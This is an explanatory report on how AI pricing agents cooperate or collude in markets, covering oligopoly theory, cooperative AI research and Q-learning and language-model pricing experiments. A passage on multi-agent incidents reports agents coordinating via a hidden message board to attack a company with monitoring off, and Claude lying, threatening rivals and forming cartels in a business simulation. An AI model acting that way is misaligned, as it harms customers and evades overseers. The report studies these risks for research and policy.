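# Cooperation and competition among AI agents in markets: when a change of stance helps and when it becomes collusion

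## What it means for an agent to cooperate or compete in a market

Many firms now use software to set their prices. Similar software bids in auctions, negotiates supply terms and divides shared resources such as bandwidth. An AI agent, in this sense, is software that chooses prices, bids, offers or allocations for someone without a person approving each choice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites a count of more than 130 companies selling automated pricing software in 2021.

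What an agent earns in a market depends on what the other agents do. Its stance toward them is cooperative if it gives up immediate gain for joint gain, and competitive otherwise. Economists have long studied this choice in humans, mostly in oligopolies, markets with so few sellers that each one notices what the others charge. Calling a stance cooperative does not imply approval, since two sellers who both refrain from cutting prices are cooperating even though their customers pay more as a result.

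### The agents, and how their stance changes

The simplest agents follow fixed rules. A shop owner might set the software to charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than twelve dollars. The rule determines the agent's stance, though the person who wrote it may not have thought of it that way. A rule to undercut rivals is plainly competitive. A rule to match any rival's price gives rivals a reason not to cut prices, since a cut won't win them customers for long, even though the rule looks competitive.

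Q-learning agents find their own rule by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise (typically, the prices that all sellers charged last period) and a column for each price it can choose. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run value of that price in that situation, and each period the agent updates one cell using the profit it has just made. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to learn about the alternatives. Learning one cell at a time is slow, and the agents in the paper needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. The bandit algorithm is a simpler method that has no rows and tracks only how profitable each price has been, so it cannot make its price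 depend on what a rival did last period.

Large language model (LLM) agents are the newest kind of pricing agent. The model reads a prompt containing the product's cost, recent prices and sales, and an instruction such as "maximise long-run profit", then replies with a price. The firm doesn't need to train anything. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set the prices of a small real shop, as an early case.

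An operator can change an LLM agent's stance through its prompt, sometimes without intending to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), changing a few lines of the prompt shifted prices markedly. Keppo and colleagues instructed agents to care about either a short or a long time horizon, and neither instruction covered how to treat the rival. Pairs of short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level, while pairs of patient agents settled roughly 22% above it.

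An agent can also acquire its stance through training. A Q-learning agent learns to cooperate or compete from the profits it earns during training, without being told to do either. The designer still influences the outcome by choosing how often the agent experiments, how much it remembers and how heavily it weighs future profits.

An agent can also change its behavior in response to what others do. Conditional cooperation means cooperating while the other side does. One version is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which an agent repeats its last choice if it paid well and switches if it did not. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning agents in its simplified market learned this rule. Suppose two such agents both charge a high price and one of them cuts its price. The agent that cut does well, so it keeps its price low. The other does badly, so it cuts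 its price too. Both then do badly, so both return to the high price in the third period. The agent that cut first has had one good period and one bad one. Both agents followed the same rule throughout, but an outsider who saw only the prices could easily think they had changed strategy twice.

### Who pays for the cooperation

Suppose a workshop's agent buys parts from a supplier's agent. The parts are worth 100 to the workshop if they arrive this week and 96 if they arrive next week. Delivering this week requires overtime and costs the supplier 90, while delivering next week costs 70. If both agents guard their information and haggle over the price of delivery this week, they have a gain of 10 to divide. If the workshop's agent admits that it can wait and the supplier's agent admits that rushing is expensive, they can agree on next week, and the gain is 26. At a price of 83, each side is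 better off by 13. Each agent gave up something to reach this deal, because admitting that you can wait weakens your bargaining position on price. In this example, nobody else is worse off.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods and both keep their prices high. Each gives up the immediate gain from undercutting the other, and both earn more as a result. For the two agents, this has the same structure as the workshop's deal. The difference is in how it affects outsiders, meaning those affected by a deal or a price who have no part in setting it. Here the outsiders are the customers, who pay for the sellers' extra profit.

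To judge whether cooperation in a market is desirable, one adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, including those who had no part in the agreement. The parties' roles alone do not settle the question. A buyer and a seller can sign an exclusive contract that shuts out a third firm, and rival manufacturers can agree on a common plug that benefits their customers. The agents' own payoffs do not settle it either. Many experiments on cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game does not include payoffs for customers, so a high rate of cooperation in it shows that an agent can sustain joint gain with a partner, but not whether that cooperation is desirable.

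### A pricing game with two sellers

The size of the harm is easier to see in a worked case. Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in a simple market with two sellers, and Fish and colleagues later reused it, with the same numbers, for LLM agents. Each seller pays a cost of 1 per unit. Both products have quality 2. Each period the sellers choose their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same moment, and the buyers then divide themselves according to a logit formula, a standard way of turning prices into market shares:

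share of seller 1 = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and A₂ = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)

A₁ and A₂ measure how attractive the two offers are. The number 0.25 is the degree of differentiation, and the smaller it is, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper product. The 1 in the denominator is the appeal of buying nothing, an outside option with a value of 0 (e⁰ = 1). Without it, buyers could not leave the market and joint profit would have no ceiling. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), which uses the same demand model, notes that the exit of consumers keeps the monopoly price finite. Profit is the share multiplied by the margin, p − 1, with the total number of buyers set to one.

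Suppose each seller considers only its own profit this period. If it raises its price slightly, it earns more on each unit it sells but loses some buyers to its rival and to the outside option. With logit demand, the two effects cancel when the margin equals 0.25 / (1 − own share). When both sellers satisfy this condition, each charges 1.473, sells to 47.1% of buyers and earns 0.223. The price of 1.473 is the Nash price, at which neither seller could earn more this period by changing only its own price. This literature calls the Nash price "competitive" even when it is well above cost, as it is here because the products differ and some buyers will pay extra for the one they prefer.

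A single owner of both sellers would lose nothing when a buyer switched between the two products, only when a buyer left altogether, so the condition becomes margin = 0.25 / (1 − combined share). This holds at the monopoly price of 1.925, where each product sells to 36.5% of buyers and earns 0.337. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, regardless of the cause.

When two independent sellers both charge 1.925, each has an incentive to cut its price to 1.662, the most profitable price for one period if the other stays at 1.925. If one seller cuts, it earns 0.412, while its rival is left with a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.201, less than if both charged the Nash price.

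| Prices of sellers 1 and 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Share of buyers who buy | Average gain per buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.473 and 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 94% | 0.715 |
| 1.662 and 1.925 (seller 1 cuts) | 0.412 | 0.201 | 84% | 0.457 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 | 73% | 0.327 |

The last column shows who pays for the sellers' gain. In a logit market, the average buyer's gain, compared with having nothing to buy, is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the formula's denominator. When prices rise from the Nash to the monopoly level, the two sellers together gain 0.229 and the buyers lose 0.388, or about 1.7 for each 1 the sellers gain. The difference is value lost because some people who would have paid more than cost no longer buy.

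Researchers usually compare experiments on a scale, here called the profit index. The index is the agents' profit minus the Nash profit, divided by the gap between monopoly and Nash profit, so 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the monopoly level. It is not proportional to price, because profit rises steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price. For example, if both sellers charged 1.662, each would earn 0.293, which gives an index of 0.61, although the price would be only 42% of the way from Nash to monopoly. Prices can also be above the monopoly level when the index is below 1, since sellers who overshoot that level earn less.

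### Why repetition matters

If the two sellers meet only once, they cannot sustain the high price. Against a rival charging 1.925, each does best to charge 1.662. The best response to 1.662 is about 1.55, the best response to 1.55 is about 1.51, and so on down to the Nash price of 1.473, where neither seller gains by changing its price. This holds even if both sellers foresee the outcome and would prefer to stay at 1.925. In theory, the same is true if they meet ten times and know it. In the tenth period they have no future cooperation to lose, so both charge the Nash price. Neither then has a reason to keep its price high in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

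The workshop and its supplier have little or none of this problem because they can write their deal into a contract and enforce it in court. Rival sellers cannot sue each other for charging too little. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes collusion as a contract with no third party to enforce it, so each seller must find it in its own interest to comply at every moment. Repeated dealing can give sellers that interest.

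The usual way to model this is to give each seller a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it places on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them cuts its price, after which both charge the Nash price forever. Let C be the collusive profit (0.3375), D the profit from the most profitable cut (0.4117) and N the Nash profit (0.2229).

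A seller that never cuts earns C in every period, which is worth C / (1 − δ) today. A seller that cuts earns D once and N from then on, which is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). Staying at the high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 = 0.393

A seller therefore keeps charging the monopoly price if it values a dollar of next period's profit at 40 cents or more today. The threat is also believable, because once both sellers expect the Nash price, neither can earn more by charging a different price.

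The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) find a threshold of 0.5 for two sellers with identical products, where a tiny price cut wins the whole market and the punishment wipes out all profit. Keppo and colleagues assume that a seller that deviates can only drop straight to the Nash price. Applied to the logit game, that restriction would limit the profit from a cut to 0.368 and lower the threshold to 0.21, which makes the high price look easier to sustain than it is. A milder punishment raises the threshold, to about 0.65 if the sellers return to the monopoly price after a single period at the Nash price.

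None of these thresholds is demanding. Ivaldi and colleagues relate the discount factor to the interest rate R per period by δ = 1 / (1 + R). A threshold of 0.393 corresponds to an interest rate of about 154% per period, and for an agent that changes its price every day, a period is a day. Patience alone does not bring sellers to the monopoly price. If it did, nearly every market with two sellers and visible prices would be there. Charging the Nash price forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many patterns in between, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which of them an industry will reach. The theory establishes that selfish sellers can hold a high price without any goodwill between them, but whether software reaches such a price in practice is an empirical question.

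It also rules out collusion by some agents. An agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to resist a profitable price cut, and one that cannot remember past prices cannot punish others for cutting theirs. Calvano and colleagues use this to check earlier work. In 2008, the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learning agents kept output low and prices high, and called this collusion. But their agents restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. The threat of punishment cannot have kept prices high under those conditions, and Calvano and colleagues suspected that the agents had failed to learn how to make money.

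### Two meanings of "collusion"

Economists distinguish two forms of collusion among sellers. In explicit collusion, rivals communicate to agree on prices, quantities or customers, as in a classic cartel. In tacit collusion, prices stay above the competitive level without communication because rivals punish a seller that cuts its price, meaning that they respond in any way that makes the cut unprofitable. The law treats the two very differently because it mostly forbids agreements rather than high prices, and Ivaldi and colleagues remark that lawyers might do better to call the tacit form "tacit coordination".

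Researchers use "collusion" in two ways when they study learning agents. Under Harrington's strict definition, firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. High prices alone do not qualify. Harrington points out that sellers who persuade a government to impose a price floor also end up with high prices, but without punishing one another. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) explains that the definition requires the response to a departure to make departing unprofitable, and carrying out that response to be in the punisher's own interest. A rival that happens to lower its price after another firm's cut may meet neither condition.

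The broad definition, which Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn proposed in 2024, is based on outcomes: algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. Fish and colleagues quote and adopt it. Harrington is an author of both definitions, and the 2024 paper presents the broad one as provisional, on the grounds that a precise one would be premature. The rationale for the broad definition is that the price harms consumers, whatever strategy or learning process produced it, a point Bichler and colleagues cite from other work by Abada.

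Each definition covers cases that the other does not. If a programmer writes two agents to punish each other's price cuts, the agents collude in the strict sense but not the broad one, because a human designed the result. If two agents drift to high prices through errors in learning, they meet only the broad definition. Two papers show how the second case can arise. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand with ordinary statistics and maximise only current profit. The model rules out every channel for collusion, yet the firms still go through recurrent periods of collusive prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can sustain a supracompetitive price without punishment, and warns that tests designed to find punishment can miss such pricing.

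Calvano and colleagues defend the strict usage on practical grounds. They argue that agents that keep prices high because they have failed to optimise earn less than they could, so firms would soon replace them and a competition authority need not worry much. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes this as the prevailing view and challenges it. The defence seems to assume that firms watch their software closely, but a manager whose profits rose after installing an agent has little reason to ask whether they could have risen further.

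In this report, "collusion" means collusion in the strict sense as well as explicit agreements, and "supracompetitive price" means any high price, whatever its cause. The broad definition of collusion would assume an answer to what keeps prices high, which is one of the main points in dispute. The distinction doesn't change the harm to customers, who are equally badly off paying 1.925 whether or not the sellers collude.

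Klein (2020), in *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion*, found a sizeable group of sceptics who thought the alarm about self-taught cartels was unfounded. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, still finds two explanations for high prices in the literature, one in which algorithms learn to answer a rival's moves in kind and one in which they make statistical mistakes. Three views of AI agents in markets come out of this work and of research on cooperation more generally. The first is that agents should be able to cooperate and to change their stance, because agents that can only compete will miss deals that would benefit everyone involved. The second is that pricing agents learn to collude unaided, so the same ability costs customers money when rival sellers' agents have it. The third is that high prices often arise without any collusion, from the way agents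 learn and the way firms set them up, so looking for cooperation between agents would not reveal the cause in those cases.

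## The case for agents that can cooperate and change stance

Many of AI's best-known successes came in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) thought this had skewed the field. In their rough count of citations to work on several interacting agents, 10–15% of those from machine-learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% of those from economics papers. Yet most real dealings mix common and conflicting interests, as the workshop's dealings with its supplier do. Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research programme, cooperative AI, to help people and machines find the joint gains in such dealings.

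The programme starts from the point that loyal agents are not enough. Much safety research tries to make an agent do what its user wants. Even if it succeeds completely, and the workshop's agent is loyal to the workshop and the supplier's agent to the supplier, the two can still haggle over delivery this week and miss the better deal next week. Dafoe and several of the same co-authors brought the argument to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI* (2021). They doubted that other AI research would produce cooperative skill as a by-product, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary by one co-author's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science.

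The behaviour of recent language models gives that doubt some support. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six of them play social dilemmas, games like the prisoner's dilemma in which individual and joint gain conflict. The models consistently defected when they met only once, whether or not they reasoned at length first. But defecting in a single round maximises an agent's own payoff. The result shows that better reasoning does not produce cooperation when the payoffs are against it, but it is weak evidence of what the models would do if the payoffs favoured cooperation.

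### Why a fixed stance does badly

In each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The table gives the ten-round score of the strategy in each row against each opponent.

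| Own strategy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Constant defector | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector by 9 points to 14, because it cooperates in the first round and defects after that. This loss is small compared with the 30 points it can earn with a partner willing to cooperate. In a population with only these two strategies, tit-for-tat earns more on average than constant defection when more than one player in 17 uses it.

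Unconditional cooperators make it harder for tit-for-tat to beat constant defection. Let c, d and t be the shares of unconditional cooperators, constant defectors and tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat beats constant defection only when 16t > 20c + d. If there are as many unconditional cooperators as tit-for-tat players, defectors score higher, because they earn 50 from every unconditional cooperator they meet. So an agent that always cooperates does badly itself and rewards others for defecting. The argument favours agents that cooperate conditionally, provided enough other agents do the same.

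Cooperation is also harder to sustain when players know which round is the last. A player who knows that its opponent uses tit-for-tat does best to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth round, for 32 points. Cooperation can then unravel from the last round to the first, as it does for two sellers who know they will meet ten times. Dafoe and colleagues point out that for cooperation to unravel completely, each player must know the number of rounds, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows this, and so on through at least as many levels as there are rounds. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating, so understanding the other side better sometimes makes the outcome worse.

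### The four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group what agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding another agent means predicting what it will do, and often also working out what it wants and believes. To keep cooperation going, an agent needs to predict roughly how its partner would respond to a defection. Starting to cooperate is arguably harder, because neither agent has yet seen cooperation work, so they have to imagine it or discover it by chance.

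Communication helps when there are several stable outcomes and the players need to settle on the same one. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and hunting hare gives 0. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least about 55% likely to join. If one hunter says "stag", the other can believe it, because a hunter who expects company wants to hunt the stag. Communication helps less when interests conflict. A supplier wants the workshop to believe that overtime is expensive whether or not it is, so the workshop has less reason to trust the claim.

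Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat that others can rely on. Understanding and talk do not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, since both players know everything about the game and each still does better by defecting. A player can solve the problem with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then chooses between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A binding promise to cooperate unconditionally would leave the player who made it worse off. Conditional promises are hard to make alone, and people mostly make them through contracts.

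Institutions are the rules and customs around the agents that make the other three easier, such as courts, reputation systems and auctions. The programme's best recent measurements are of institutions. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports how the models in CoopEval did when the researchers kept the games fixed and changed only the rules around them. A score of 0 means the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 means the payoff when everyone cooperates.

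| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.227 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 |
| Mediation (agents may hand their choice to a third party) | 0.695 |
| Contracts (agents may agree on payments that depend on their actions) | 0.801 |

All of these arrangements can support full cooperation in theory, but in practice the models did best when the arrangement stated the new incentives explicitly and worse when they had to interpret a history. Adding more history lowered the score. Tewolde warns that the study tried only one or two versions of each arrangement, so the ranking could change. Still, the same models playing the same games produced both the 0.072 and the 0.801. Operators may therefore get more cooperation by changing the terms of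 the agents' interaction than by changing the agents.

Funding has moved in a similar direction. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports the field, gave priority in its *Research Grants 2025* call to understanding and evaluating what agents can do and tend to do. In June 2026, it and several partners offered up to $10 million for work on large populations of agents run by different parties. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* asks for realistic test environments, a science of how networks of agents behave and fail, stress tests of the systems that handle identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight. Much of this work concerns the risks of interaction, which the call presents alongside the opportunities for shared benefit.

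### How to build an agent that shifts

Axelrod, the political scientist whose tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, attributed its success to four properties, which Dafoe and colleagues repeat. Tit-for-tat is nice, because it starts by cooperating. It is provocable, because it answers defection with defection. It is forgiving, because it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. It is clear, so the other player can work out its strategy.

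Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in round three of the ten-round game, the other retaliates in round four while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting until the end, and each finishes with 26 instead of 30.

Win-stay, lose-shift, the rule of repeating a choice that scored well and changing one that did not, repairs this mistake within two rounds. After the same accident, the two players finish with 30 and 25. Their joint total is 55 instead of 52, and the gap grows in longer games. But the player who slipped still gets the 30 it would have had without the slip. It gained 2 by defecting (5 instead of 3) and lost 2 in the round of mutual defection that followed (1 instead of 3). With these payoffs, the rule barely deters a deliberate defection, and not at all if the player discounts the future.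 Against a constant defector, the rule alternates between cooperating and defecting and scores only 5.

Both rules assume that each move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect", but real decisions rarely are. For example, a delivery may be late because the partner defected or because of a flat tyre. *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents a conditional cooperator for games without such labels. The method first trains two policies, one to maximise the players' total payoff and the other to maximise the agent's own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps estimating how much its partner has gained by departing from it. When the estimate passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then switches back. In the ten-round game,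 a player gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so the punishment would have to last two rounds, one more than win-stay, lose-shift provides. The method needs a good estimate of the partner's earnings, which a rival firm may not reveal.

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that chooses among strategies it calculates in advance from the game's payoffs. Some push for a particular outcome and punish the partner for departing from it, while others follow the partner's lead. The agent also has an aspiration, or target payoff. It keeps using a strategy that meets the target, and otherwise lowers the target and may try another strategy. The agent did well against other software but did not reliably establish cooperation with people until it could exchange short, non-binding messages with them. With messages, people and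 machines cooperated at levels that rivalled those between people. This is good for a buyer and a seller, but if two sellers exchange messages about what each will charge, that could amount to explicit collusion.

The agents so far respond to what the other side does. A further line of work has agents take into account how the other side learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its own strategy, θ₁, to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though the other's strategy θ₂ were fixed. Two such learners usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, in which the agent instead tries to raise

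V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The added term is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own payoff V₂, and η is the size of that step. The agent can now take into account that answering defection with defection moves the other agent's next step toward cooperation. Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat without being told to reciprocate. The calculation is demanding, and the agent must know or estimate the other agent's payoffs and learning method.

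*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that gets a similar effect with less computation. It assumes only that the other agent tends to choose actions that benefit itself in the long run. The method multiplies how much better than expected the agent has done so far by how much its current action benefits the other agent. If the agent has done better than expected, it becomes more likely to choose actions that help the other. If it has done worse, the first quantity is negative, and it becomes more likely to choose actions that hurt the other. The result is again a kind of tit-for-tat, and it works in games where moves aren't labelled "cooperate" or "defect".

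*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show that changing stance is not useful in itself. The simulation places 10,000 players on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player is always in one of two modes. In the strict mode, it cooperates only if the number of cooperating neighbours reaches a set threshold. In the other, it uses Q-learning. In the version relevant here, a robustness check on the main model, a player changes mode whenever its reward is lower than in the previous round.

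With a threshold of 0, 1 or 2, cooperation was high but kept oscillating. When nearly everyone cooperates, Q-learners learn that defecting earns a higher reward. They defect until too few cooperators are left to exploit, then return to cooperating. With a threshold of 3 or 4, cooperation disappeared. The starting conditions explain much of the difference. A random half of the players cooperate at first, so about 69% of players have at least two cooperating neighbours but only 31% have at least three. With a threshold of 3 or 4, most players in the strict mode therefore begin by defecting, which gives their neighbours reason to defect.

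Even with a threshold of 3, roughly 75% of choices were cooperative when players chose their mode at random each round and chose the strict one less than about a third of the time. Above that share, cooperation fell to about 25%, and past 41% it vanished. Players who switched whenever their reward fell were in the strict mode 50–60% of the time, well above the level at which cooperation vanished. A falling reward is a poor signal because a player can't tell from it whether a neighbour has turned hostile or is only trying something out. The model differs greatly from a market, but its results suggest that an agent's tolerance matters as much as its ability to switch.

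### The same skills in the hands of rivals

Dafoe and colleagues, who founded the programme, listed collusion among the downsides of cooperative AI early on, citing Calvano and colleagues on pricing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as equal in standing to failures to cooperate, and divides what can go wrong among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two agents of the same firm that both order the same part have miscoordinated, since they wanted the same thing and failed to arrange it. The workshop's and supplier's agents are in conflict if they fight over a gain of 10 and miss the 26. The two shops that keep their prices high are colluding, and the harm comes from their successful cooperation.

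A remedy for one of these failures can cause another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) describes how AI companies' training may be doing this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test found one another through a hidden message board and attacked the company Hugging Face together. OpenAI thinks that training agents to serve as subordinates of other agents made them more willing to go along with the group. Anthropic, meanwhile, had trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing simulated businesses.

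The Hugging Face case is weak evidence about markets because the agents shared a task, and OpenAI had turned off monitoring and loosened the models' refusals for the test. The cartels are more relevant. They emerged from training with a competitive aim, to make Claude harder to exploit, yet they involved cooperation with rivals.

Dafoe and colleagues expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to others is a side effect that will often be smaller. If everyone gets better at coercion, they expect the gains to cancel out, much as chess players' rankings stay the same when they all train harder. They also point out that larger cooperative groups have historically tended to do better than small predatory ones.

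The pricing game is a counterexample to the first of these arguments. When the two sellers move from the Nash price to the monopoly price, their customers lose more than the sellers gain. A fair reply is that the argument is about widely shared skill, and the skill is not widely shared when only two sellers have it and their thousands of buyers act separately. But many markets have this structure.

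The Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that raise welfare in many settings than on skills that also help agents deceive, manipulate or threaten. Dafoe and colleagues suggest cheap talk as a candidate for the first kind, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good. They also suggest reputation systems and hardware that can verify what happened, because these help honest agents more than liars. Another candidate is commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts.

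The skills on this list protect agents from their partners but don't protect outsiders from what the partners do together, so the list distinguishes cooperation from coercion but not from collusion. Two rival sellers, for example, would both use a channel that helps them keep prices high. Verification would help them too, because each seller in a cartel has to worry that the other will secretly cut prices. A contract between them would need their consent but not their customers'.

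In the theory behind CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, then repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each make that outcome stable. Two sellers with a fixed list of possible prices meet this condition, since each earns more at the monopoly price than at the Nash price. A contract requiring a seller that cuts its price to pay the other 0.075 per period would make the monopoly price stable, because a seller can gain at most 0.074 by cutting. A mediator would also work if it charged the monopoly price for both sellers when both handed over their pricing, and the Nash price for a seller that did so alone. CoopEval's score is calculated the same way as the profit index, so a pair of pricing agents at 0.8 would count as a success in research on cooperation and as a cause for alarm in research on collusion.

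Tewolde accepts that evaluators must ask who benefits and who loses, and says work is under way on whether these arrangements can support useful cooperation without helping collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists whether beneficial skills can be developed selectively as a research question. It held a seminar on the idea in March 2022.

Selecting pricing agents for their skills therefore looks unworkable, but selecting them for how they use those skills has better prospects. The Foundation distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent could in principle keep its ability to reciprocate and use it with suppliers and customers but not with rivals. It would have to recognise which of these it was dealing with, and someone would have to test it in games that count outsiders' losses. Some evidence suggests that training can change such tendencies. Anderson reports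 that the lying and the cartels disappeared when Anthropic left the training responsible for them out of Claude Opus 4.8. But that training also included lessons in resisting hostile agents, so removing it may have made Claude easier to exploit.

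## The case that pricing agents learn to collude unaided

The second view is that pricing agents can collude even when firms ask them only for profit. The evidence comes from Q-learning agents and LLM agents. Q-learning agents learn by trial and error to set high prices and punish rivals that undercut them, but this takes hundreds of thousands of periods. LLM agents reach high prices within a few hundred periods, with no training by the firm, but what keeps their prices high is much less certain.

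### How a Q-learning agent updates its table

Let Q(s, a) be the table's estimate of the long-run value of charging price a in situation s. After charging a price, the agent sees its profit π and the new situation s′, and updates that cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The term in square brackets is the profit just earned plus the discount factor, δ, times the value of the best cell in the next row. The new estimate is a weighted average of this term and the old estimate, and the learning rate, α, is the weight on the bracketed term.

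Take the two-seller pricing game, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both sellers charged the monopoly price of 1.925 last period. In that row, the agent's estimate for charging 1.925 again is 6.75, which is what 0.3375 per period forever is worth at this discount factor. Its estimate for cutting to 1.662 is 7.00, so it cuts. It earns 0.412 and moves to the row for "I charged 1.662, my rival charged 1.925". Suppose the best estimate in that row is only 6.20, because the rival usually lowers its own price at that point. The agent's new estimate for cutting is

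0.85 × 7.00 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.90

If the same thing happens twice more, the estimate falls to 6.81 and then to 6.73. That is below 6.75, so the agent now prefers to keep its price high.

The rule contains nothing about rivals, cooperation or punishment. The rival's response affects the agent only through the 6.20. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would ignore that number, compare 0.412 with 0.3375, and keep cutting its price.

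But the rival is learning too, so the 6.20 keeps changing. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment if it explores enough, but there is no such guarantee when two agents learn at once. They might never settle, or might settle on poor policies, and the only way to find out is to run them.

### What the agents learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each agent 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. The agents remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period. Each agent's Q-table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one for each pair of previous prices, and 15 columns, one for each price it could charge next, for a total of 3,375 cells.

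The agents began by choosing entirely at random. In period t, an agent picked a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. In the version covered in most detail in the paper, β was 0.000004, so an agent still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. On this schedule, an agent visited each cell about 20 times through random choices alone.

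A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, after between about 400,000 and several million periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations, and 0.85 in the version they examined most closely.

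If both sellers charge the same price, an index of 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.77, roughly two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The average buyer's gain falls from 0.715 to about 0.45. In 28% of sessions both agents ended on the same constant price, and in 37% they ended on constant but different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices.

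The result did not depend on simple market conditions. When demand varied at random, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.80, or to 0.70 with larger shocks. It was also 0.70 when the agents had 100 prices to choose from, which gives them many more ways to fail to coordinate. When the two products were identical, it was above 0.77.

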